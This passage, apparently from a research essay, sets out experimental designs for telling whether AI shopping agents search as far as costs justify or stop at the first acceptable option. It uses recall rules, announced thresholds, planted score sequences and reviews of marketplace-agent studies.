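The experimenter can also reveal the value of a single unopened option. Suppose the agent has opened four pages and the best option so far is worth 82. Without more information, a cost-optimal searcher and a first-acceptable stopper would both stop here. Before the agent buys, the shop announces that option 12 is worth 99. Opening that page costs 2 points and improves the agent's best option by 17 points, so a cost-optimal searcher opens it, while a first-acceptable stopper still buys the option worth 82.

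The agent has to open option 12 before it can buy it. Otherwise, it could get the 99 without paying for another inspection. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order of inspection and the best stopping rule can both change when a searcher may take an option without inspecting it.

The announcement also has to come after the agent has found the 82. If the agent knew about the 99 from the start, a satisficer might open that page first and find it acceptable. The experimenter can restart a copy of the run and add the announcement at that point. The instructions should mention from the beginning that the shop sometimes reveals a score and that these scores are always correct.

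An agent might open option 12 just because it takes the announcement as a hint. To check, the experimenter can announce a value of 83 in other runs. If the agent already holds an 82, opening the option would gain 1 point and cost 2, so a cost-optimal searcher would leave it closed. Such a searcher should open the option only if its announced value is above 84, or above 90 if an inspection costs 8 points. A satisficer that raises its standard when it hears about something better would also open the 99, but it has no reason to follow a cutoff that changes with the inspection cost.

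The cutoff also measures the agent's hidden cost without relying on its beliefs about the other pages. If an agent already has an option worth 82 and opens revealed options only when they are worth more than 86.5, it behaves as though each inspection costs 4.5 points, 2.5 more than the stated cost.

Refusing the 99 would imply a hidden cost of at least 15 points. We can check whether that is plausible from the agent's earlier choices. Suppose it has seen 34, 71, 58 and 82. It kept looking after the 71, when another look was worth 4.2 points on average, so if its beliefs were correct, its hidden cost can't exceed 2.2 points. A constant hidden cost therefore can't explain both continuing after the 71 and refusing the 99.

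An agent that opens the 99 is harder to classify. It can weigh a certain gain against a cost, but it may still use a fixed standard when the gain is an average over many possible pages. Most capable models will probably open the 99, so this test is better at identifying agents that strictly stop at the first acceptable option than at confirming that an agent searches as far as costs justify.

Weitzman's rule for choosing which option to open first applies to both the 99 and the 83. As *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) summarizes it, the searcher calculates each box's reservation value as if it were the only box, then opens boxes from the highest reservation value down until it has found a prize worth more than the reservation value of any unopened box. At a cost of 2 points, a page known to be worth 99 has a reservation value of 97, and an ordinary page has one of 80. An agent holding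 an 82 should therefore open the 99 and then stop, but it should leave a page known to be worth 83 closed, because that page's reservation value is 81. The rule assumes that the options are independent, so the sorted list needed its own calculation.

The order in which an agent opens pages can also be evidence of how it searches. Suppose some laptops have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, while others have a one in four chance of scoring 82 and otherwise score 0. An agent that wants an acceptable laptop, one scoring at least 80, as quickly as possible starts with the second kind, because 25 percent of them are acceptable, compared with 20 percent of the first kind. A cost-optimal searcher starts with the first kind, which has a reservation value of 80, compared with 74 for the second, because some of those laptops score well above 82.

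### Taking the first proposal

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a clear case of satisficing. In their simulated market, AI agents acting for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. Each customer's agent is instructed to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

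The agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Among the models charted in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement, GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents are "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

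In a separate test, a search returned three identical businesses, and the frontier models chose each position in the list about equally often. This suggests that they don't generally prefer whatever comes first. The agents could see the whole list at once, whereas proposals arrived one at a time, so they probably favored the first proposal because they stopped waiting for others.

The satisficing conclusion, however, depends on whether the later proposals could have been better. Bansal and colleagues describe the three businesses in the list test as identical, and they give no other setup for the proposal test. If the proposals came from the same three businesses at the same prices, an optimizer would have been indifferent between them, because the score was the value of the order minus its price, with no penalty for waiting. Even a tiny hidden penalty for waiting would make the first proposal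 the best choice. If the proposals were identical, then, the result fits optimal search as well as it fits satisficing.

Taking the first proposal would be more revealing if the prices differed and the agent expected other proposals to arrive. An experimenter could ensure both. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal at $10, $12 and $14, and their proposals arrive in random order. The agent knows the three prices and that the order is random, and it can return to an earlier proposal. If waiting for each further proposal costs 50 cents, a cost-optimal agent refuses a first offer of $12. If waiting costs $2, it accepts the $12 but still refuses a first offer of $14. An agent that accepts anything below $15 takes the first proposal in every case.

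When Microsoft raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, most models still contacted only a few businesses. Microsoft similarly interprets this as accepting options that were "good enough". But a cost-optimal searcher's reservation value doesn't depend on how many options remain, so contacting only a few businesses is consistent with both rules. Contacting more may not have helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, and its customers' total benefit fell from about 1,700 to 1,350 as the number of results grew.

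### Eighty-eight pages of results

Agents face a harder test when a shop changes the order of options for its own benefit. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine mock marketplaces, each in two versions. The steered version uses eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored slots, rankings that favor certain products, and extra steps for reaching the others. The control version has none of these but keeps the same request, products, prices and best purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of control runs and 17.3 percent of steered runs.

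In one experiment, Li and colleagues took a single inferior product out of its usual place in the list and gave it a sponsored slot close to the top. The agent visited the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it. It bought the product in none of the runs before the move and in 48 after it.

Neither stopping rule explains this result if the agent judges one product at a time by a fixed threshold. In 45 of the original runs, the agent looked at the product and didn't buy it, so the product must have been below the threshold. Moving it up the page should not have made it acceptable. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence affects both whether agents see a product and how they treat it afterward.

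The slot also added a "sponsored" label, so the experiment changed both the product's position and its labeling. The label may not have made the product more attractive, since in Wang's exploratory tests a similar label made four of five models less likely to choose a tool with a heavily promotional description. An experimenter could separate the two effects by moving the product without labeling it in some runs and labeling it without moving it in others.

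The larger version of the shop has 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90 percent of control runs. In the steered version, all 50 runs stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the customer's requirements but was not the best.

Without the matched control, these 50 failures could have meant that the task was too hard. The control also rules out a habit of buying from page 1. Even in the control, the best product was never on the first page of the default order, so the model must have looked further, filtered the products or sorted them differently in most control runs.

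Success in the control still doesn't show that the model compared costs and gains. Each request combines fixed requirements with a preference, such as the lowest price. An agent asked for the cheapest suitable laptop can find it among 2,112 products by sorting them by price and stopping at the first laptop that meets the requirements. Researchers could check the logs of the control runs to see how often the model did this.

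The model also did not always take the first acceptable product it saw. In another test, Li and colleagues reversed the order in which the request mentioned two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. All 100 runs stopped within the first three pages. In 86 of them, the model bought whichever inspected product was best on the preference mentioned first. It was comparing products within a small set, so what needs explaining is why it didn't inspect more.

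One possible reason is that the steered version required additional steps to reach some products, which made searching harder as well as changing the order. Those steps alone had little effect in a smaller shop with about 70 products per task, where GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product in all 60 runs without them and in 57 with them. Changing only the rankings reduced the number to 45. But additional steps might matter more when there are 88 pages to search.

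At high effort, the same model bought the best product in 90 percent of steered runs in the smaller shop. An agent that weighs effort against gains might well search a small shop thoroughly and stop early in a large one. However, the steered shops also differed in what they showed first. The smaller shop promoted six products per task, while promoted products filled the most prominent positions in the larger shop, including the first page.

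Another possible reason is that the model trusted the ranking. If it believed that the shop listed the most suitable products first, stopping on page 1 could have been optimal. Li and colleagues gave the model an optional tool for checking, before it bought anything, whether its search was complete and its facts were settled. With this tool alone, it bought the best product in 66.7 percent of steered runs. Written instructions, including a warning against buying a product merely because it was acceptable, raised the figure only to 13.3 percent. The tool did not make pages easier to open, so a large hidden cost per page is a less likely explanation than a mistaken belief that the search was complete.

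To test these explanations, the experiment would need to vary the cost of searching. Li and colleagues did not charge for steps, and no run reached the limit of 250. A follow-up could score the products as in the laptop shop, disable sorting and filtering, and vary the price per page of results between runs. It could also randomize the default order and tell the agent so in half the runs. If the agent goes beyond page 1 only when it knows the order is random, its earlier stops probably came from trusting the ranking. If it takes an acceptable product from page 1 whatever the price, even when it knows the order is random and can state what another page is worth, a fixed standard is the more likely explanation.

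## Allowing or forbidding a return to earlier options

When an agent can go back to any laptop it has looked at, passing one up to keep searching adds only the cost of the next inspection. If each page closes for good once the agent opens another, the agent also loses the laptop it passed up. An experimenter can switch between these two versions of the shop by changing one sentence in the instructions. A cost-optimal searcher should lower its threshold for accepting a laptop when it can't return to earlier ones, while an agent with a fixed standard should keep the same threshold in both versions.

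Forbidding a return to earlier options changes the reservation value, the threshold for stopping, only when the list of options is short. If the agent can return, the threshold is the same however many options remain. That same threshold also applies without returns if options never run out.

### Working backward through five pages

Suppose the shop has five laptops, each inspection deducts 2 points, and the agent can't return to a laptop's page after leaving it. An agent that reaches the fifth laptop has to take it.

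The calculation starts with the agent's last decision, which is whether to take the fourth laptop or give up 2 points to see the fifth. The fifth is worth 50 on average, so continuing is worth 48, and the agent should take the fourth if it scores more than 48.

At the third laptop, going on means paying 2 points to see the fourth and then deciding again. Let *v* be the threshold on the next page, which is also what the agent expects if it rejects that page. The next laptop scores below *v* with probability *v*/100, and the agent then moves on and expects *v*. Otherwise it takes the laptop, which is worth (100 + *v*)/2 on average. Together these come to 50 + *v*²/200, so after the inspection cost, going on is worth

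48 + *v*²/200.

| Page | Value of going on | Threshold without recall | Threshold with recall | Fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 − 2 | 48.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 48 + 48.0²/200 | 59.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 48 + 59.5²/200 | 65.7 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 48 + 65.7²/200 | 69.6 | 80 | 80 |

The cost-optimal searcher opens 3.4 pages on average and scores 75.6 when it can return to earlier options, compared with 2.6 pages and 72.2 when it can't. An agent with a fixed standard of 80 does as well as the cost-optimal searcher when it can go back. When it can't, it still opens 3.4 pages, often ends up with whatever is on the fifth page, and scores only 66.9.

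The planted sequence 34, 51, 70 can be used here too. If agents can return to earlier pages, both the cost-optimal searcher and the first-acceptable stopper keep searching after the 70, because viewing another page gains 4.5 points on average and costs 2. If they can't return, the cost-optimal searcher takes the 70, while the first-acceptable stopper still keeps searching.

Unlike the tests of cost and quality, this one needs a short list. With twenty laptops and no recall, the threshold on the first page is 79.7, too close to the threshold of 80 with recall for any experiment to distinguish them. The test also works better when the charge per inspection is small. At half a point per page, forbidding returns lowers the third-page threshold from 90 to 61.8, but at 8 points it lowers it only from 60 to 50.8. This difference gives the experimenter a second check, because an agent that takes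 ten points off its standard whenever returns are forbidden would show the same drop at every charge.

The prediction holds even if each inspection has a hidden cost. If that cost is 2.5 points, the best threshold with recall is 70 on every page, while without recall it falls from 64.2 on the first page to 45.5 on the fourth. An agent that holds out for 70 on all four pages, with or without recall, is not behaving like an optimizer with that hidden cost.

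The experimenter needs both versions of the shop. In the version without recall, an agent whose aspiration level drops by a few points per page could pass for a cost-optimal searcher, because both accept less and less as the pages close. The version with recall distinguishes them, because the agent's standard will still drop there while the best threshold stays at 80.

### What going back reveals

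When the agent can return to earlier options, the experimenter should check whether it does. Suppose it opens three of the five pages, finds options worth 34, 71 and 58, and then buys the one worth 71. Neither of the two main rules produces this choice. If the agent searches as far as costs justify, its best option is worth 71 both before and after it opens the third page, so opening one more page gains 4.2 points on average each time. If that gain justified opening the third page, it also justifies opening the fourth. If the agent instead uses a fixed standard and rejected 71 the first time, it would reject it again.

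Several other rules do produce it:

- The agent's aspiration level may have fallen from 75 to 70 in the meantime.
- An agent that doesn't know the quality distribution, or doesn't believe it, may have taken the 58 as bad news about the shop.
- The agent may have planned from the start to open three pages and take the best. Such an agent goes back two times out of three, since the best of three laptops is equally likely to be in any position.
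- It may count money already spent as part of the price of the next page. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, attribute this idea to Kogut. In the running example, the next page would then seem to cost 2, 4 and 6 points after the first, second and third pages, and the threshold would fall from 80 to 71.7 to 65.4.
- It may be using what John Hey called the "one bounce" rule, which is to stop as soon as an option is worse than the one before it.

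A single return may also be a random error, so it proves little. If the agent returns repeatedly, two reruns narrow down the explanation. In the first, the second page shows a score of 95. An agent with a falling standard or a worry about past spending takes that option, while one with a plan or a bounce rule keeps searching. In the second rerun, the third page shows a 74 instead of the 58. An agent that planned to view three pages stops there, but one with the bounce rule keeps searching because the score has just risen.

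A return to an earlier option counts as evidence only if the agent makes it while pages remain unopened. In a list of five, an agent with a threshold of 80 opens every page without finding a good enough laptop about a third of the time. It then goes back to the best one it saw, unless that was the last one it opened. About 26 percent of its searches end in such a return, compared with 1 percent in a list of twenty.

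De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), whose *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* is described in Dean's slides, studied online book purchases. They rejected the model in which shoppers search sequentially and know the price distribution, in large part because shoppers went back to earlier stores. A model with a fixed number of visits described the shoppers better. Returns alone would also be consistent with shoppers learning about prices as they searched, but these shoppers' decisions to keep looking did not depend on the prices they saw.

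### People who could choose from endless offers

Taking away recall, the ability to return to earlier options, changed what people did, although it should change nothing if options never run out. Hey's *Still Searching* (1987) reported that people were less likely to follow a threshold rule when they could go back, but gave no significance test. Neugebauer, Di Cagno and colleagues (2014), in *Recall Searching with and without Recall*, repeated the experiment with 56 participants, half of whom could return to earlier offers. Each participant played five rounds and could request as many offers as they liked within three minutes, a limit that mattered only once. They knew the distribution of offers and paid between 10 and 100 points per offer.

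Participants with recall requested an average of 5.6 offers per round, and those without it requested 3.8. A few people searched far too long. One paid 100 points each for 30 offers, or 3,000 points in total, although no offer could be worth more than that. These cases don't explain the gap, because the published data for each participant give a median of 4.5 offers per round with recall and 3.0 without.

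Neugebauer and colleagues also confirm Hey's other observation. About 80 percent of rounds with recall fitted a threshold rule, compared with about 90 percent of rounds without it. Part of that difference may come from how they classified the rounds, because a search that ends at the first offer automatically fits some threshold. Such searches made up a third of the rounds without recall but only a quarter of those with it.

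Neugebauer and colleagues suggest that people search longer when they can return to earlier offers because knowing they can't lose a good offer makes them too optimistic, while people who can't return are too afraid of losing one. But being able to return doesn't always lead to too much searching. Participants in Bhatia and colleagues' box game could return to any box and still opened far fewer than they should have.

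The gap narrowed with experience, from 5.9 offers versus 3.2 in the first round to 4.4 versus 3.6 in the last. Neugebauer and colleagues describe the effect as disappearing, but with 28 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be real and still not reach statistical significance. An AI agent that starts every run with an empty memory is always in its first round, so any such effect could not fade with experience.

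An experimenter can use a shop with endless options as a control for the five-page test. If an agent lowers its threshold there when it can't return to earlier pages, it is either reacting to the loss of recall itself or treating the supply as limited. Its lower threshold in the five-page shop is then weaker evidence that it calculated how low to set it.

### People who could run out of offers

Recall should matter when offers are limited, and Cox and Oaxaca tested this directly in a 1996 experiment. According to Neugebauer and colleagues' summary, people searched longer with recall than without it. Cost-optimal search predicts an increase, while a fixed standard predicts no difference. But the increase was smaller than cost-optimal search predicts, and Cox and Oaxaca could not explain the shortfall by risk aversion, because people acted as if they were more risk-averse when recall had made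 the search less risky.

The plane-ticket experiments by Baumann and colleagues did not let people return to earlier tickets, but they show how people's thresholds change as options run out. In the first experiment, 129 people each completed 200 searches through up to ten ticket prices, which averaged $180. The best price limit rises slowly at first and then steeply, just as thresholds in the five-page shop fall by growing amounts from one page to the next (3.9, 6.2 and 11.5 points). But people raised their limits by about the same amount from one ticket to the next.

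A three-parameter model with a straight-line threshold fitted almost exactly as well as a ten-parameter model that estimated a separate threshold for every position. A model with the optimal curve, shifted and tilted to suit each person, fitted noticeably worse. People were too easily satisfied early on and too demanding at the end. On the ninth ticket they should have accepted any price below the average, which would be half of all tickets, but they accepted only 28 percent. Their earnings were just 6 percent below the best possible. The pattern held in another experiment with prices based on 60 products from Amazon, and people showed no sign of improving with practice.

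A standard that falls in a straight line fits neither a fixed standard nor cost-optimal search. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* points out that using such a rule doesn't require working backward from the end. The decline could be a rough response to having fewer tickets left, or people might lower their standards at the same rate even if they could return to earlier tickets. Only a version that allows returns could distinguish these explanations. Casner's participants could return to earlier draws, and their minimums often drifted down even when they knew the distribution, so some of the decline may not be a response to running out of options.

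Five pages are too few to show whether an agent's thresholds follow a straight line or the optimal curve, because the best-fitting line comes within about 2.3 points of all four optimal thresholds. Ten pages are better because, at 2 points per page, the optimal threshold drops by only 5 points between the first page and the fifth but by 24 between the fifth and the ninth.

### Paying to keep an offer open

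Some airlines let customers hold a fare for a small fee. Marcu and Noussair studied this kind of option in a search experiment with 177 students as sellers. Offers were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and every offer after the first cost 10. Searches were limited to four offers in some groups and ten in others. In some rounds, participants could pay a fee of 10 or 40 to freeze one offer and return to it later. Each person completed 180 searches.

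The best policy near the end of a search has two cutoffs. The searcher accepts high offers, holds middling ones and rejects low ones. In the five-page shop, an agent that can hold the fourth laptop for 1 point should take it if it scores above 75.5, hold it if it scores between 14.1 and 75.5, and reject it if it scores lower. An agent that always takes the first acceptable laptop would never spend a point to hold one, because it has no use for laptops below its standard.

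Participants did pay to freeze offers, but less often than they should have. In the short searches without recall, they froze an offer in 38 percent of rounds when the fee was 10, compared with an optimal 72 percent. They froze less in the searches with ten offers, as the theory predicts for longer searches, even though a held offer stays useful for longer there. This result is harder to explain by a general preference for keeping options open.

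Under the theory, a searcher should also go back to a frozen offer only at the end. In the short searches, most people who went back did so at the end, but in the long ones many went back sooner. Neither main rule produces such early returns.

Marcu and Noussair compared optimal search with models of regret, risk aversion, short-sighted planning and attention to past spending, and none did better overall than optimal search. They did not test a fixed standard, but their figures are evidence against one. When people could neither freeze an offer nor return to earlier ones, they looked at an average of 2.25 offers in searches with at most four and 3.52 in searches with at most ten. A fixed standard that gave an average of 2.25 in the shorter searches would give only about 2.6 in the longer ones, so people must have been choosier when more offers were to come.

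Comparing certain recall with no recall is a better way to tell the two stopping rules apart than making recall uncertain. In some groups in the experiment, participants had a 50 percent chance at each stage of being able to return to earlier options, but this changed the optimal search so little that Marcu and Noussair did not expect to detect a difference. *Consumer Sequential Search* also made earlier options available with a known probability.

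### Asking for the thresholds

Inferring thresholds from stopping decisions takes many decisions, so some experimenters ask for the thresholds directly. Angelovski and Güth, in *When to Stop*, had some participants state a complete set of acceptance thresholds before the search began. An agent can do the same for the first four pages, once with recall and once without. Its answers may differ from what it does on real pages, and it may look up the textbook solution when asked, so the stated thresholds can only supplement the log.

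Another method is to ask searchers how much compensation they would need to not search at all. According to Marcu and Noussair, Schotter and Braunstein (1981) did this in *Economic search* and also varied the degree of recall. In the five-page shop, a cost-optimal searcher should ask for 75.6 points if it can go back and 72.2 if it can't.

### Closing pages to an agent

No published experiment seems to vary whether AI agents can return to earlier options. The nearest example is in *MemoryArena* (2026), a set of shopping and other tasks that test agents' memory. GPT-5-mini opened the first moisturizer in a list and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at the same product, went back to the list, opened four more and bought the fifth for $13.45. *MemoryArena* calls the first behavior satisficing and the second optimizing, and treats backtracking as part of the difference.

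But these agents went back to the list, not to a product they had passed up. They bought the last product they opened, as an agent would if it stopped at the first one under $15. The example doesn't show whether they would have behaved differently if the earlier products had sold out.

To forbid a return, the experimenter can let the agent buy only the laptop on the page it has open, and mark each laptop as sold once the agent opens another. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses a similar restriction in a web-search task, where the agent must go back to the search page before it can start a new search. In the version with recall, the agent must be able to go back without losing points. If it has to reopen a page to buy from it and loses another 2 points for doing so, the best threshold is no longer 80. *Consumer Search with Costly Recall* (Janssen and Parakhonyak, 2008) treats that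 case as a separate problem.

Closing a page doesn't remove it from the agent's context window, the text the model can see when it decides what to do next. An agent that reads a 22 on the fifth page can still see the 70 from the third, and may try to buy it. The attempt will fail. An agent that thought it could go back also had good reason to pass up the 70 in the first place, so its choices in the closed shop look just like those of a first-acceptable stopper with a standard of 80. A cost-optimal searcher that overlooked the sentence in the instructions saying that it couldn't go back would therefore be misclassified.

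The shop should repeat on every page that earlier laptops are gone. Before the agent decides, the experimenter can copy the run and ask the agent in the copy which laptops it can still buy. If it names one from a closed page, or the agent in the original run later tries to buy one, the run can't be used to determine which rule the agent follows. The experimenter should report how often this happens, since dropping these runs without saying so could remove mostly long searches and make the agent seem less selective than it is.

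The scores of options an agent has passed up can affect it even when it knows it can't return to them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that unproductive work left in an agent's run can keep it on the same path, and that the added text length doesn't fully explain this effect. In a stopping test, something like regret is a more likely problem. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* includes a model of people who accept an option only if it beats both the optimal threshold and the best option they have passed up.

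Two prepared histories can check for this in the closed five-page shop. One shows laptops scoring 34, 51 and 62, and the other shows 66, 51 and 62. A cost-optimal searcher rejects the first two laptops in both and takes the 62, which is above the third-page threshold of 59.5. An agent that won't settle for less than it gave up takes the 62 only in the first history. Deleting the closed pages from the context should remove this difference between the histories. If the experimenter deletes them in the main test, the version with recall needs the same deletions, plus a list on every page of the laptops still for sale and their scores. Otherwise the two versions differ in what the agent remembers as well as in what it can buy.

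## Announcing a threshold

A researcher can also tell the agent the minimum score that counts as good enough, and see whether it begins to accept the first option that meets it. The interpretation of the result depends on whether this threshold affects what the agent earns.

Suppose the laptop shop awards 100 points for any laptop scoring 70 or more and nothing for the others, and subtracts 2 points for each page viewed. The threshold is then part of the goal. A cost-optimal searcher stops once it finds a laptop that meets the threshold, because looking further can't earn it more points. Until then it continues, because each new page has a 30 percent chance of earning 100 points and uses up only 2. A first-acceptable stopper with a standard of 70 does the same.

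Suppose the agent still earns the laptop's score minus 2 points per page, but the instructions add that the shop calls scores of 70 or more "acceptable". This is a *payoff-irrelevant threshold*, an announced standard that doesn't change how the agent is scored. The cost-optimal threshold is still 80, but an agent that uses the shop's standard will stop at the first laptop scoring 70 or more.

| Threshold the agent uses | Inspections on average | Value of the laptop | Score |
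|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |

Adopting the 70 loses the agent only 1.7 points per run, so the experimenter should again compare thresholds instead of scores.

The version with the threshold in the goal is still useful as a control. If an agent keeps searching after finding a 75 in that version, where stopping is clearly best, it may be ignoring thresholds in its instructions altogether. Its indifference to the "acceptable" label would then be weak evidence about whether it optimizes. Agents do ignore such instructions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, models at best partly followed a stopping rule written into the prompt.

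A threshold in the goal can even distinguish the two rules if it is hard enough to reach. If only a laptop scoring 99 or more earns the 100 points, opening another page earns 1 point on average and deducts 2. A cost-optimal searcher stops after the first page, while a first-acceptable stopper opens a hundred pages on average if the list is long enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the same weakness in a learning algorithm built to satisfice at a given level, whose exploration does not settle when that level is too high.

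### Announcing a number above the optimum

An agent that stops at 70 after being told that 70 is acceptable may not have used that label as its threshold. If it had a hidden cost of 2.5 points per inspection, it would have stopped at 70 anyway. Runs without a label can rule this out, but not the possibility that any mention of acceptable scores makes the agent stop sooner. To test that, the experimenter needs to tell the agent in other runs that 90 is acceptable.

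| Agent | No label | 70 "acceptable" | 90 "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-optimal searcher | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Adopts the label | Its own standard | 70 | 90 |
| Hidden cost of 2.5 points | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Any label adds that hidden cost | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Optimizes, but treats the label as a minimum | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Optimizes, but treats the label as permission to stop | 80 | 70 | 80 |

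Only an agent that adopts the announced threshold will have a stopping point below 80 in one condition and above 80 in the other. Two planted sequences are enough to show this. When 70 is announced and the options are 34, 51 and then 75, the adopter buys the 75, while the cost-optimal searcher continues. When 90 is announced and the options are 34, 51 and then 85, the adopter continues, while the cost-optimal searcher buys the 85.

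An agent may also shift its threshold by only part of the change in the label. If its observed threshold is 76 with the low label and 82 with the high one, it has moved 6 points for a 20-point change in the label, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio would be 1 if the agent fully adopted the label and 0 if it ignored it.

An agent that ignores the label isn't necessarily optimizing, because it may have its own fixed standard, such as 80. Changing how many points each inspection deducts distinguishes the two, and it also lets a single label test whether the agent will stop too early or search too long. A label of 70 is far below the optimal threshold of 90 when an inspection deducts half a point, but above the optimal threshold of 60 when it deducts 8. An agent that has adopted the label stops at 70 in both cases.

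If the announced threshold is 90, the instructions should also say that the agent has to buy something. Sometimes none of the twenty options on a list will reach 90, and an agent might then buy nothing because it took the threshold as a condition for buying. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, consider that a satisficer might take the best option, take none, take the last one or choose at random when nothing meets its standard. An agent that adopted 90 as its standard could do any of these, so what it buys after exhausting the list is poor evidence of its threshold.

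Sandorf and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study by Stüttgen and colleagues in which people sometimes kept looking after finding a satisfactory option, perhaps to confirm their choice. An agent that adopted the 70 label as its threshold and did the same would see the 75, open one more page, find a 60 and go back to buy the 75. The log would show it continuing past the 75, as a cost-optimal searcher would, but only the adopter would go back with pages still unopened.

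### The number as a hint

An agent that follows the label may not be a satisficer, because people who mention a number usually have a reason, and an agent working for them should take notice. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a change in the instructions can alter an optimizer's behavior only by changing its available actions, its rewards, or its beliefs. The label doesn't change the available actions or the scoring rule, so an optimizer should ignore it unless it treats the label as information, for example about what the user really wants.

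The agent doesn't need to be very sure that the user cares only about reaching the announced number. Suppose that number is 70 and the agent has found a 70. Opening another page gains an average of 4.5 points under the stated scoring rule, but nothing if the user just wants a 70. If the agent thinks the chance that the user just wants a 70 is above 56 percent, the average gain falls below 2 points and it should stop.

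Even less doubt about what the user wants is enough to change an optimizer's behavior under the high label. Suppose reaching 90 is worth 100 points to a user who insists on it. An agent holding a laptop just below 90 gains 0.5 points from another page under the stated rule, but 10 points if the user insists on a 90. It should continue if it thinks there is more than a 16 percent chance that the user insists. An optimizer that is unsure what the user wants can therefore shift its stopping point in both directions, just as an adopter does.

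Models respond to such cues. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models chose products from pictures of shop shelves. When the prompt only asked for a product of some category, they read the prices but based their choices on the product. When it described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1 percent higher price reduced a product's sales by about 2.3 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash and 2.7 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, close to the average in published studies of real sales. The prompt had given the models information about the shopper, so it would be odd to count their response as a fault.

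The first remedy is to state the scoring rule beside the label: "You earn the score of the laptop you buy, minus 2 points per page. The word 'acceptable' has no effect on what you earn." The experimenter can then copy the run and ask the agent in the copy what it would earn for a laptop scoring 69 after three pages, and for one scoring 71. The answers are 63 and 65. An agent that answers zero for the 69 has mistaken the label for the goal, so its stopping at 70 isn't evidence of satisficing. The experimenter can also ask whether the user would prefer a laptop scoring 95 to one scoring 72, since an agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still suspect that the user doesn't care about the difference.

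Another remedy is to attribute the number to a source that has no information about the user. The instructions could say that the shop drew it at random, or that it comes from a form used for printers. If the agent follows a number from the user but not a random one, it was probably inferring something about the user from the number. If it follows both, that explanation is much weaker.

But even a random number can influence an agent without becoming its standard. Psychologists use the term anchoring when a number people have just seen shifts their later estimates toward it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tests language models for this effect with demonstrably irrelevant numbers. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports anchoring in negotiations over a camera, where a starting price of $550 generally led to higher final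 prices than one of $520. That is weaker evidence, because a buyer can infer something about what a seller will accept from the seller's opening price.

To check for anchoring, the experimenter can put the 70 or the 90 in the shop's street address without labeling anything acceptable. If the agent's threshold moves as much as it did with the label, the number alone explains the shift.

### One under $50, or the cheapest

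Ordinary shopping requests are a more natural way to run the test. "Find headphones under $50" sets only a threshold, while "find the cheapest headphones under $50" also requires the lowest price. The CAVEAT requests by Li and colleagues combine thresholds with criteria to minimize or maximize.

Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $30 and $80, and the user pays $1 for each page the agent opens. If the best price so far is *b*, another page saves (*b* − 30)²/100 dollars on average, which equals the $1 fee when *b* is $40. An agent that wants the lowest total should therefore search until it finds a pair for $40 or less. It should refuse a pair at $45, for example, because another page would save $2.25 on average. On average, this agent opens five pages and the user pays $40, including page fees. If the agent instead takes the first pair under $50, it opens 2.5 pages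 on average and the user pays $42.50.

The test plants a pair priced at $45. When the request is for any pair under $50, both rules accept it. When the request is for the cheapest pair, the cost-optimal searcher keeps searching, while the first-acceptable stopper still buys the $45 pair. This reverses the prediction for the "acceptable" label, where the cost-optimal searcher keeps its threshold and the adopter changes its own. An agent that simply reacts to any change of wording would have trouble producing both patterns.

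Both requests need to be more precise than people usually make them. Taken literally, "the cheapest" ignores the page fee, so an agent might open every page. The request should ask for the lowest total of price and fees. "Under $50" leaves open whether $35 is better than $49. Models fill such gaps differently. In Kireyev's hotel test, the average price of the rooms each model booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night on identical tasks. If the threshold is meant to be the whole goal, the request has to specify that all prices under $50 are equally good.

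The wording of the threshold also matters. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) states budgets as a maximum, an explicit range or "around" some amount. It treats an "around" budget as a spending target, so a basket can fail by being too cheap. An agent told to spend "around $50" would have good reason to refuse a $35 pair, so that wording is useless for this comparison.

### What researchers have tried with agents

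No published experiment appears to have varied a numerical threshold for an AI agent's search while holding the scoring rule fixed. Shopping benchmarks test price limits and the choice of the cheapest option, but in separate tasks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tests whether agents stay within a budget, such as $25 for a fitness watch, and in other trials whether they choose sensibly among products that differ only in price. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) includes 26 requests for the cheapest offer across four shops, but these aren't versions of its other requests, so if an agent searches longer on them, the products may be the reason.

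The closest experiment concerns effort rather than search. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The tasks, prize and judging stayed the same, but only some prompts ended with an appeal to do well. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives the wording of one such appeal, which warns against a "merely adequate" essay and asks the model to "maximize the final essay's quality, not merely to complete the request".

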